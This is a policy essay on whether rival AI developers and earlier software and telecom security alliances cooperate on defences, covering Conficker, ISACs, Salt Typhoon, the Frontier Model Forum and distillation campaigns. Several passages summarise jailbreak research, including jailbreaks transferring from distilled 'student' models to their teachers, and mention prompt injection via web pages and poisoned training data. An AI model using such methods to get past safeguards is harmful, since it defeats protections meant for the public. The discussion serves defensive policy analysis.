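In the model, protection also costs a firm the same whatever the other firm does. For AI developers, much of the burden is delay, and delaying alone is worse than delaying together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms choosing how fast to develop, and starts from the fear that if one slows down "a rival will press ahead". This probably moves the real problem closer to the cases in the table where promises need penalties.

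Attackers also respond to defenses. Kunreuther and Heal note that a visible burglar alarm sends burglars to other houses. Hidden devices mostly benefit other people. They cite Ayres and Levitt's (1998) study of Lojack, a car tracker that thieves can't detect, which found that buyers received less than 10% of its total benefit to society. Most model safeguards resemble the visible alarm, because an attacker can send a request and see whether the model refuses. Misuse then moves to whichever model is easiest to exploit. This gives each developer a strong reason to protect its own model, so it may not undercount the benefit of security in the way the economic model predicts. But its protection does little for the public while an easier target remains.

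There is little direct evidence that AI developers underinvest, and nobody can observe what a developer would have spent if it had counted all the harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names misaligned incentives as one reason developers' internal evaluations tend to fall short, since the companies judging the risks are also "optimizing for capabilities, speed, and market position". *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) builds on Kunreuther and Heal's idea to derive underinvestment when financial firms use AI agents, but this result is also theoretical.

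The best objection to the second premise is that companies can be made to take the harm into account without forming an alliance. A developer already has good reason to guard its weights because they are its most valuable asset, although their theft may hurt others too. The law could strengthen this incentive by making developers pay for the losses they pass on. A developer would then buy protection at any cost below (p + q)L, or 60 in the example. But it would be difficult to prove which developer was responsible. Investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Pan Am bomb to one bag, and an attack that used several AI models could be just as hard to trace to any one of them.

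### What sharing does to each company's own spending

Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could solve the airlines' problem by requiring members to screen bags and letting them refuse bags from airlines that didn't. AI companies have mostly begun with a milder measure, sharing information. Economists disagree about whether sharing makes companies spend more on security or less.

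Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, find that sharing security information makes firms spend less on security. Suppose two similar firms would each spend 100 on security alone, and each now shares half of the knowledge its spending produces. In the simplest version of their model, a partner's knowledge is a perfect substitute for one's own. Each firm then cuts its spending by a third, to about 67, and remains exactly as secure as before because it also benefits from half of its partner's 67.

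In other versions, sharing can raise or lower security. In one numerical example, it raises a firm's chance of a breach from 0.185% to 0.194% because the firm cuts its own security spending. The firm still benefits, since it saves more than the extra breaches cost it. Customers and bystanders who would suffer from a breach get none of that saving.

The model also shows why members free-ride. If one of the two firms stops sharing, its partner must return to spending 100 and still passes on half, so the first firm needs to spend only 50. The partner then has no reason to keep sharing, and once it stops, both are back to spending 100. When Gordon and colleagues let firms choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that nobody shares anything, even though sharing costs nothing in the model. They propose charging each member for the others' losses when these exceed the level expected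 under full sharing. An alliance could do this only if it could verify what each member had lost.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. Buyers in the model trust a company more when it works with its rivals on security, and they buy more. When one firm shares or invests more, the other does the same. The effect is stronger for large firms and for firms whose products are close substitutes, a description that fits the leading AI developers fairly well.

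Gal-Or and Ghose's result depends on that extra trust. If cooperation drove customers away, the firms would share nothing. Even with the extra trust, they hold some information back because shared secrets can leak. Gal-Or and Ghose describe an incident in which a hacker intercepted documents from CERT, a US centre that collects reports of software flaws, and posted the details of a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product. They also find that firms would need extra incentives to share as much as is best for society, even if they were maximising their joint profits.

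Which model applies probably depends on the danger. Businesses that let AI agents read their email care whether strangers can hijack those agents, so a developer can win customers by cooperating on defenses against prompt injection. Few customers choose a model for how well it resists people trying to make biological weapons, so developers seem more tempted to free-ride on that problem. The record of security alliances in software and telecoms is a better test than either paper, since both are theoretical.

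The prompt-injection competition provides some evidence from the AI industry. Several developers and the British and American government institutes supported it, and the prize pool was only $40,000. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), further rounds ran until at least August 2026, so the participants apparently found the cost acceptable. But the organisers gave each developer only the attacks on its own models and on models with published weights, while the two institutes received the full set. The attacks on Opus 4.5 worked best against other models, yet the organisers did not pass them directly to the rivals who could have learned most from them. A developer with strong defences also has the least to gain from such an exchange, since attacks on weaker models rarely work against its models.

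### When common defences fail together

Another objection to joint action is that it could make companies' defenses too similar. If they all adopt the same filter, an attacker who finds a way past it can use the same method against every company.

Research on jailbreaks gives this argument some support. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open-weight models and found that jailbreaks transferred better between models that represent text in similar ways internally. They then trained some models on others' answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks developed on the "student" then worked better on the "teacher", so distilling a model this way can give an attacker a realistic practice target. Chang and colleagues tested small models and found that two built on the same base had almost the same weaknesses (a correlation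 of 0.984), compared with 0.811 for separate training runs on the same data.

Whether a shared filter is safer than separate ones depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose five developers each have their own filter, and each filter has an independent 10% chance of failing in a given month. The chance that at least one fails is 41%, and the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If the developers share one filter of the same quality, both figures are 10%. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one filter to fail, so the shared filter is safer against that person. It is much more dangerous when an attack does more damage the more systems it hits, such as instructions hidden on a popular web page that every company's agents read. Real filters don't fail independently, so the true difference is smaller than in this example.

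Companies can avoid much of this risk by sharing the attacks they discover instead of their defences. Each company can then test its own safeguards against every shared attack, and the safeguards stay different. When Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates by how well they worked on one model, the best template stayed the best on a model from a fresh training run only 27% of the time. A developer can therefore use a shared list to decide which attacks to try, but would still have to do its own testing to find out which is most dangerous to its own model.

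## What earlier security alliances in software and telecoms achieved

Competing companies have worked together to defend shared systems since at least 1984, so the economists' models can be compared with actual results. The best-documented case is a group formed in 2009 to fight a computer worm.

### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and infected computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Infected machines joined a botnet, a network of computers that the worm's author could control remotely. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, gives estimates of the botnet's size from 5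 million to 15 million computers.

The worm's author needed a way to send instructions that defenders couldn't cut off by shutting down one server. Each day, every infected computer generated the same new list of 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them. The author could generate the list too and had to register only one of the names, while defenders had to block all 250. Defenders couldn't register a name themselves and use it to make the worm delete itself, because the worm accepted only code with the author's cryptographic signature. But researchers soon worked out the algorithm, which let them calculate each day's list in advance.

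FireEye, working with Microsoft and others, had tried this kind of blocking against an earlier botnet, Srizbi. It worked for about two weeks, but FireEye couldn't afford to continue and the attackers regained control. By January 2009 another small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 Conficker names a day, largely at its own expense. Piscitello (2010), who worked for ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, reports in *Conficker Summary and Review* that this approach came to look "fundamentally unsustainable".

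The joint effort against the Conficker worm took shape at a meeting in Atlanta on 3 February. Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, which managed .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, agreed to block the domain names the worm would use, and ICANN waived its fees. The Chinese registry also agreed quickly, though the group had worried about getting help from China. The Conficker Working Group, whose members included Microsoft, Symantec, F-Secure and AOL, went public on 12 February. By then it had registered every name the worm would use for the next ten days.

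Members had no contract with each other. Malware researchers listed the domain names, registries blocked them, and Georgia Tech, which the competing companies accepted as neutral, stored the data about infected machines that tried to make contact. One member told The Rendon Group that "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would quit.

The worm's author responded within weeks with a new version, which most of the group called Conficker C. Starting on 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across about 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .in). Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) reports that this at first looked impossible to counter.

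If the defenders overlooked one name in every 100,000, they would have about a 7% chance of missing any in a month at 250 names a day. At 50,000 a day, they should expect to miss 15 a month. But the larger list also had a drawback for the malware's author. Each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so a single missed name would have reached about 1% of infected computers that day.

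ICANN had less than a month to reach the registries of more than 100 countries, and some of its contact details were wrong. Some registries wanted a court order before acting, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. But the vast majority cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked every name on the list.

The Conficker Working Group only partly succeeded in keeping the author from controlling the botnet, though nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed considered it successful at this. In March, the working group failed to register two or three domain names (the history gives both figures), which helped the author upgrade nearly a million computers to version C. These computers could also pass updates directly to each other without using domain names. In April, the author used this channel to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere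 and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the software, for $50 to $100 each.

The group cut the author off from millions of machines running the older versions, but not from those running the newer ones. It may also have prevented something much worse, such as an attack on internet infrastructure, though nobody knows whether the author ever planned one.

The group did much worse at cleaning infected computers, which members described to The Rendon Group as an "absolute failure". Asghari and colleagues analysed records of computers still trying to make contact and found that nearly a million remained infected after six years, even though the attackers had long since abandoned them. Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers notify infected customers and clean their machines, but a comparison of 62 countries found that these centres had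 no visible effect. Differences in technological development and in the use of unlicensed software explained much more. However, staff at the German centre said much of their country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened.

Blocking worked better than cleaning because the registries could do it themselves. Cleaning required millions of computer owners to act, and most of them had probably never heard of the group.

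Growth also strained the group. Its core members mostly knew each other from earlier efforts, but by late March its mailing list had at least 300 people, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams, which helped but made coordination harder. Volunteers burned out. Some national registries later stopped blocking version C's domain names, and some complained of the cost. US agencies received information from the group but, according to most members who discussed it, gave little back.

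The members recommended hiring two or three staff, agreeing early on who may use shared data, setting up a formal way of making decisions, and planning for a long fight. The Rendon Group got its evidence from 15 members, who also reviewed the draft, so its account may be too favorable to them. But Piscitello, also an insider, was fairly blunt about the weaknesses, concluding that blocking names "does not scale" and that "scaling trust is hard". ICANN later created a procedure for registries to request contract waivers in an emergency.

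### Permanent centres for sharing information

ISACs are permanent and each deals with any threat to its sector, whereas the Conficker group was improvised for a single threat. In May 1998, President Bill Clinton issued a directive encouraging the private owners of critical infrastructure to create such a centre. Financial firms launched theirs in 1999, and industries such as electricity and water followed. Members report attacks and receive warnings based on other members' reports, often with the victim's name removed. They accept rules about who may see the information but generally don't have to contribute any, which allows the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues predicted.

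The number of break-ins ISACs prevent is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what their members would have suffered without them. Figures from a related US government system suggest that voluntary sharing can be fragile. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

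The government and the telecoms industry set up the National Coordinating Center for Communications in 1984, well before the directive, and it later became the sector's ISAC. Unusually, it is part of the government, within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that this had made some companies hesitate to share sensitive data. He said they also withheld signs of activity that seemed minor but turned out to be "actually tethered to bigger activity".

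Clancy also gave an example of sharing that worked. Criminals use devices called SIM boxes to send spam calls and messages that are hard to block. T-Mobile learned to recognise the boxes and told other carriers what to look for, which helped those carriers find and block them on their own networks. A carrier may find a box but not the server controlling it, which can be on a competitor's network. The example is good evidence that sharing can help companies find threats they would miss alone, though it comes from an executive who was promoting a new sharing centre.

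### Early warnings and embargoes

Microsoft's Active Protections Program, which started in 2008, tells selected security companies about flaws in Microsoft's software shortly before the patches come out. Attackers study new patches to find the flaws they fix, so customers are at risk until they install the patches. The early warning lets antivirus and firewall companies protect customers in the meantime. Because the information is dangerous, members sign a confidentiality agreement, and Microsoft can expel anyone who breaks it.

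In March 2012, days after Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature, code for exploiting it appeared on a Chinese website. The code included data from a confidential report by Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, which was strong evidence of a leak. Microsoft concluded that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company in the programme, had broken its agreement, and expelled it in May, after the code was already public.

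A second case is less clear. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The attacks began around 7 July, a day before Microsoft released its first patches and about two weeks after it started notifying programme members. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the details. The timing is suspicious, but a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so the attackers may have had other clues.

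In August 2025, Microsoft stopped giving example attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Even a member with honest staff can have legal duties there that conflict with its promise to Microsoft.

The Meltdown and Spectre flaws tested secrecy on a larger scale. They affected processors in most of the world's computers and could let a program read data belonging to other programs. Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre in June 2017. The chip makers, the main operating-system developers and the largest cloud companies then kept the flaws secret while they prepared fixes. They agreed to an embargo, under which nobody would go public before 9 January 2018.

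The secret lasted about seven months, which is impressive given how many competitors shared it. It came out on 3 January, six days earlier than planned. Changes to Linux's public code had already made outsiders suspicious. In late December, an AMD engineer asked Linux developers to exempt AMD's chips from a fix that slowed computers down, and the engineer's explanation of why the chips weren't vulnerable gave observers a strong hint about the flaw. AMD had good technical grounds for the request, but it also had a commercial interest in the exemption.

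The larger problem was that smaller cloud companies and some operating-system developers, including the makers of OpenBSD, learned of the flaws only when the public did and had to improvise. Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team either, though according to The Wall Street Journal it had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Intel said it had told companies that could help with the fixes. That rule is reasonable for keeping a secret, but it gave the best-connected companies a head start in protecting their customers. Some of the fixes were also faulty despite the months of preparation, and in late January Intel told customers to stop installing some of its updates because they were causing computers to restart.

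### Common rules for telecom networks

Telecom companies have also tried to improve security through common rules. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme with 3GPP, a standards body. Auditors examine how a manufacturer develops its equipment, and accredited laboratories test the products. Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE had all taken part by 2020. The scheme is voluntary, but operators can demand compliance when they buy equipment, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to take part. The scheme can't ensure that an operator configures the equipment safely or installs patches years later.

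The GSMA also publishes guidance on Signalling System 7 (SS7), a set of protocols from the 1970s that phone networks use to route calls and texts to each other. Its designers assumed that only trustworthy operators would have access, so a network may act on a message without checking whether the sender has the right to send it. In 2014, researchers publicly showed how to use SS7 to track phones and intercept calls. The GSMA told its members how to monitor and filter suspicious messages, but didn't force them to. In 2017, criminals in Germany used SS7 to intercept the text messages that banks send to confirm transfers, and emptied customers' accounts. Weak filtering mainly endangers a network's own customers, but knowing about the risk does little to help them because they can't see how well their network filters.

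There is better evidence about the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), which network operators started in 2014 with support from the Internet Society, a non-profit. Networks exchange announcements of which internet addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert traffic. Members promise to filter out false announcements from their customers and to register their own routes so that others can check them. Outsiders can observe much of this because routing announcements are largely public.

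In *Mind Your MANRS* (2022), Du and colleagues used public data to compare MANRS members with other networks and found that members were more likely to follow the recommended practices. More than 83% of members met the filtering requirement, and more than 95% met the route registration requirement. But networks that already took security seriously may have been more likely to join, so the difference doesn't prove that membership changed their behaviour.

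MANRS members did less well at blocking traffic with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood victims with data. Blocking it mostly protects other networks, so it has the same incentive problem as airline baggage. It is also harder to see, because outsiders usually need a volunteer inside a network to test for it. In *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (2019), Luckie and colleagues used such tests and found no evidence that MANRS members were more likely than non-members to block forged addresses.

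### Salt Typhoon and the voluntary approach

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, posed the most serious recent test of cooperation among carriers. In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal revealed that the group had broken into US telecom companies. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), says it breached at least eight. Officials later estimated that the campaign had affected at least 600 organisations in more than 80 countries, according to Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules* (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell said that the hackers exploited carriers' systems for legal wiretaps and could record phone calls and track the locations of millions of Americans.

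The hackers relied on publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack* (2025), Cantwell says investigators found weak passwords and routers whose owners had ignored available patches for seven years.

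By then US carriers had been sharing information through the same centre for 40 years. Better sharing might have exposed the hackers sooner, because a carrier that sees one strange connection may not realise it is part of a campaign. But the carriers also needed to fix flaws that were already public, which no alliance required them to do.

The FCC tried to create such a requirement on 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, by ruling that a 1994 wiretapping law obliged carriers to secure their whole networks against unauthorised interception. According to *Federal Communications Commission* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, carriers had to change default passwords, require additional proof of identity at login, and limit each employee's access. A carrier that failed to patch known flaws would be breaking the law.

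Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. In October 2025, their side told the regulator that carriers had voluntarily agreed to patch vulnerable equipment faster, review who had access, disable unnecessary outbound connections, search harder for intruders, and share more information with the government and each other. On 20 November, the FCC, now with a Republican majority, voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling.

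The FCC argued that the 1994 law concerns wiretaps at a carrier's switching premises and doesn't support security rules for an entire network. That could be right even if such rules are a good idea. The FCC also made a practical argument, that collaboration responds to changing threats better than uniform requirements do. The trade associations agreed, and USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) called the January rules "prescriptive and counterproductive". The practical argument is less convincing for default passwords and flaws that had gone unpatched for seven years, because fixing them doesn't require much ability to adapt to new threats.

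Anna Gomez, the FCC commissioner who voted against the order, said that "handshake agreements without teeth will not stop state-sponsored hackers", according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. In her dissent, published with the order, she also argued that existing security requirements for carriers had not addressed the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used.

It is hard to tell whether the voluntary promises are working. Clancy says that carriers have "all made huge investments" in security since the attacks. In June 2025, Cantwell asked AT&T and Verizon for documents proving that they had fixed their networks, and by December neither had provided any. Cantwell is a Democrat who opposed the repeal, but her request was reasonable, and without the documents outsiders have to take the carriers' word. There is no good evidence about the alternative either, because the FCC withdrew its ruling after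 ten months.

The carriers' main joint response was a new information-sharing centre, the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC, or C2 ISAC. AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) lists the founders as AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo. They announced it in May 2026 and planned to start work in June. Their chief information security officers form the board. The centre keeps government agencies out of its discussions so that members can share early, unpolished findings, and then passes the useful parts to the agencies.

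The new centre's design deals with the main complaint about the 1984 centre and starts with a small group of members, but it doesn't deal with the weaknesses that let Salt Typhoon in. Carriers have combined old systems through decades of mergers, and Cybersecurity Dive notes that it is unclear how the new centre will address this. Clancy concedes that the centre won't be fully effective until more companies join, but expansion could weaken the trust that makes members willing to talk.

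Washington remains divided over whether to require more. In July 2026, GAO concluded that the FCC should have submitted its repeal to Congress before the repeal took effect, but didn't judge whether repealing was wise. In September, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to create best practices and a certification for telecom companies. According to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*, both would be voluntary. The FCC imposes binding security rules on others, such as operators of undersea cables.

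### When alliances worked, and whether AI is similar

| Arrangement | What members had to do | What held them to it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conficker Working Group | Block the worm's domain names every day | Goodwill, and lists that anyone could check | Blocked most names; failed at clean-up |
| ISACs | Follow confidentiality rules; sharing is voluntary | Other members' trust | Useful examples, few measurements |
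| Microsoft's early warnings | Keep flaws secret and protect customers | Contract and expulsion | Faster protection; one proven leak |
| Meltdown and Spectre embargo | Keep the flaws secret while preparing fixes | Mutual need for time | About seven months of secrecy; many left out |
| GSMA equipment scheme | Submit to audits and product tests | Buyers' demands | Checks equipment, not how operators run it |
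| GSMA guidance on SS7 | Filter suspicious messages | Very little | Attacks continued |
| MANRS | Filter false routes and register their own | Public routing data | Members do better on visible practices |
| US carriers' 2025 promises | Patch faster and share more | Public and political pressure | Not verified |

Unlike FINRA, none of these arrangements could fine a member. The more successful ones had some combination of a shared enemy, a narrow task, trust among a few members, and a technical check on whether members kept their promises.

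The Conficker worm was a common enemy for antivirus companies that competed for the same customers, and none of them could gain by helping its author. AI developers also have common enemies in thieves who want their model weights, criminals who use their models, and outsiders who distil the models without permission. Most of the information a developer would share about these attackers would do little to help a rival build a better model, so competition needn't prevent cooperation.

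Antivirus companies could share a list of domain names without giving away what made their products better. Sharing information about dangerous AI capabilities is harder because the danger comes partly from the developer's own product. If a developer warned competitors that its new model could plan a cyberattack or automate research, it would reveal how far ahead it was and perhaps which tests or training methods to try. Developers often can't describe a dangerous capability without describing their product, and that capability may be what customers pay for. AMD's conduct under the Spectre embargo is a mild example of what happens when a security problem affects one competitor's product more than another's.

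The Conficker group also benefited from having a narrow task, with a list of which names each registry had to block and by when. In AI, warning others about a new jailbreak or fixing a particular flaw in shared software is comparably narrow. Preventing catastrophic misuse is a broader goal, and companies can disagree in good faith about what it requires. But attackers can get around a narrow defense, as Conficker's author did by connecting infected computers directly to each other, so an AI alliance that filters one known jailbreak should expect another soon.

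The members must also be able to carry out the task themselves. AI developers can close accounts and change the safeguards on models they host, but they can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Those copies pose much the same problem as the infected computers that nobody cleaned.

Small groups can keep secrets more easily. If each member of an alliance had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 6% with six members, like the Frontier Model Forum, and about 70% with 120, like the Open Secure AI Alliance. The real probabilities are unknown and depend on who the members are. Microsoft's programme shows that one member with conflicting duties to a government can be a greater risk than dozens of members without such duties.

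But a small group can leave out the companies that most need its help. If a few leading AI developers share a warning only with each other, then smaller developers, companies that host open models and businesses that use AI agents may face the attack unprepared, much like the small cloud companies in 2018. Attacks that work on well-defended models often work on weaker ones too, so outsiders may need the warning more than the members do. The usual compromise is to share details with a small circle first and then give everyone else what they need to defend themselves, which makes the timing of the second step very important.

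Technical checks can partly replace trust. Anyone could look up whether a registry had blocked a Conficker name, and researchers can see many of a MANRS member's routes. Outsiders can see much less of the SS7 filtering and patches inside carriers' networks, and members most often fell short in these areas. This pattern fits the economic models, in which companies are tempted to neglect work that mainly benefits others and can't be observed by them. A few cases can't prove this explanation, though, since the visible tasks may also have been cheaper.

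Outsiders can check only some of the promises AI developers make. Researchers can send the same jailbreaks to every public model and compare the results, as the organisers of the prompt-injection competition did with their attacks. They can't see from outside how well a company guards its weights, whether it ran its dangerous-capability tests properly, or what a model it hasn't released can do. On these points AI developers are in a similar position to the carriers after Salt Typhoon, because their promises to one another would mean little unless they let someone inside to check.

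## How rival AI developers share information about threats

Leading AI developers warn each other about threats mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later.

The Frontier Model Forum is a business association under US tax law, a kind of non-profit that may lobby, though according to its *Our mission* it does not. Its members fund it through fees and oversee it through a board of their own representatives. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million, or about $500,000 per member, for 2025. Four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs, so the board probably leaves the technical exchange to others. The founders' 2023 statement, *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board with people from varied backgrounds, but the governing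 board has no members from outside the companies.

To join the Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, that it has a documented record of safety work, and that it intends to contribute. For membership, the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A developer several months behind the leaders can therefore meet the capability requirement, and the Forum could have more than six members without changing its rules.

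### What the members agreed to share

In March 2025, all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about what the Forum calls vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern related to frontier models.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone defeat a model's safeguards or make the model malfunction. Jailbreaks are the most familiar kind. Another would be web pages that someone has filled with corrupted text in the hope that developers will train on it. Several developers may collect the same pages, so a warning from one could help the others.

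Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, along with the people responsible and their methods. A company that caught intruders looking for its model weights could share the internet addresses they came from, so the other members could check their own records for the same addresses.

A capability of concern is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. If a member found that its new model could help a novice fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus, it could tell the others, who would then know to test for this. They can already do so with the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions cover practical problems in virus research. The test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biological risks. A $12 million research fund that the Forum now manages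 helped pay for it.

Telling rivals about a dangerous capability can show them how far ahead a developer is, whereas sharing a list of hostile internet addresses reveals almost nothing about its product. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had successfully shared the information covered by the agreement. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. None involved a member telling the others about a dangerous capability, which is consistent with such information being the hardest to share.

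The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A company that receives a jailbreak may try it on its own models, train them to resist it, or build a filter that catches it. It may not use what it learns to improve its products in other ways. This limit is fairly easy to follow for a jailbreak but much harder for information about a capability, because once researchers know that a rival's model can do something, they can't forget that it is possible. The brief mentions no penalty for misusing shared information.

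### Following a warning from one company to another

The most traceable warning came before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks its researchers had studied and the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other companies. According to the Forum's announcement of the agreement, it did the same with OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. The public record does not show which other models the jailbreaks worked on, what the recipients changed, or how long the changes took.

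A similar warning would now follow a more formal route. The company that found the jailbreak could choose whether to share it. If it did, the jailbreak would have to fit one of the three categories, and the company would send it through a confidential system that the Forum built to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Under the nine permitted uses, recipients could test their own models and fix any weaknesses they found.

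The brief reports that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". That may well be true, but the Forum has given outsiders little to check it with. It has not disclosed how many items members shared, how many came from each company, how long passed between discovery and warning, or whether a member ever refused to share something the others wanted. The economic models discussed earlier predict that some members will take more than they give, and without this information nobody outside the Forum can tell whether this is happening.

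Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But publishing annual totals for each category, or the typical delay before a warning, would hardly help them.

Recipients also have to decide which warnings to act on first. In November 2026, the Forum proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by its scope, how easy it is to use, and the capabilities an attacker gains (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A shared scale should help companies notice the worst problems quickly. But the same jailbreak can rank differently on different models, so a recipient would still need to rate it for its own.

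### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. The affected developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead incident response, which involves containing an incident and recovering from it.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When | Continuously, mostly before anything goes wrong | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
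| Who is involved | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | A company tells an authority | The company's own teams, outside specialists and those affected |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let authorities oversee the industry | To contain the damage and repair it |
| Usual basis | Voluntary | Often a legal duty | Necessity and advance planning |

Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting need different rules. Companies share more when they trust that the information won't lead to a fine or a lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if joining a sharing group could trigger a duty to report, companies "will rationally limit what they share". Experience in the US phone industry supports this, as some carriers held back sensitive data from a centre inside a government agency.

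The brief also recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other warning signs too minor for a formal report. This makes sense if companies use those channels, but a company embarrassed by a near miss can keep quiet. The brief also asks for narrow definitions of a reportable incident and deadlines that leave time for analysis. There are good arguments for both, since vague rules can overwhelm an authority with trivial reports, but both would also make reporting easier for the companies that fund the Forum.

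The Frontier Model Forum handles only voluntary information sharing. In a talk with the same title as the brief, given at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum said it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". A member that reports an incident to the Forum has therefore not reported it to any government.

### Sharing information about distillation

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors distilling their models. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. This sharing is the clearest public example of rivals using the Forum against a common opponent.

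In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid copying its models this way.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
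| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

The figures show why one company may struggle to detect distillation. They average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns. In DeepSeek's case, for instance, many accounts sent similar requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Companies that resell access to Claude ran some of these networks, and one managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

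Sharing helps because the same people may be copying several companies' models. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies confirmed its suspicions after seeing the same actors on their own platforms. It then gave technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. Information evidently went both ways, and one company used another's evidence. The public record does not show both for any jailbreak. Anthropic does not say whether this exchange went through the Forum.

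Developers also have to share information about threats quickly, so a monthly meeting would be of little use. When Anthropic blocked an account, the resellers replaced it with a new one, so a list of bad accounts soon went out of date. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

### Does this protect the public or the companies?

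Distillation hurts the companies' business. Anthropic says it lets competitors acquire abilities much faster and more cheaply than they could develop them independently. The three developers sought abilities that customers pay for, such as coding and tool use. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone was trying to extract knowledge about biological weapons. Customers may benefit from distillation if it gives them cheaper models.

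The companies argue that copied models are a safety risk because they gain abilities without the original's safeguards. Meserole told Congress that any effort to secure US critical infrastructure would be "ineffective without a parallel effort to address adversarial distillation". Anthropic adds that foreign governments could use copied models for surveillance or cyberattacks, and that distillation undermines US controls on chip exports.

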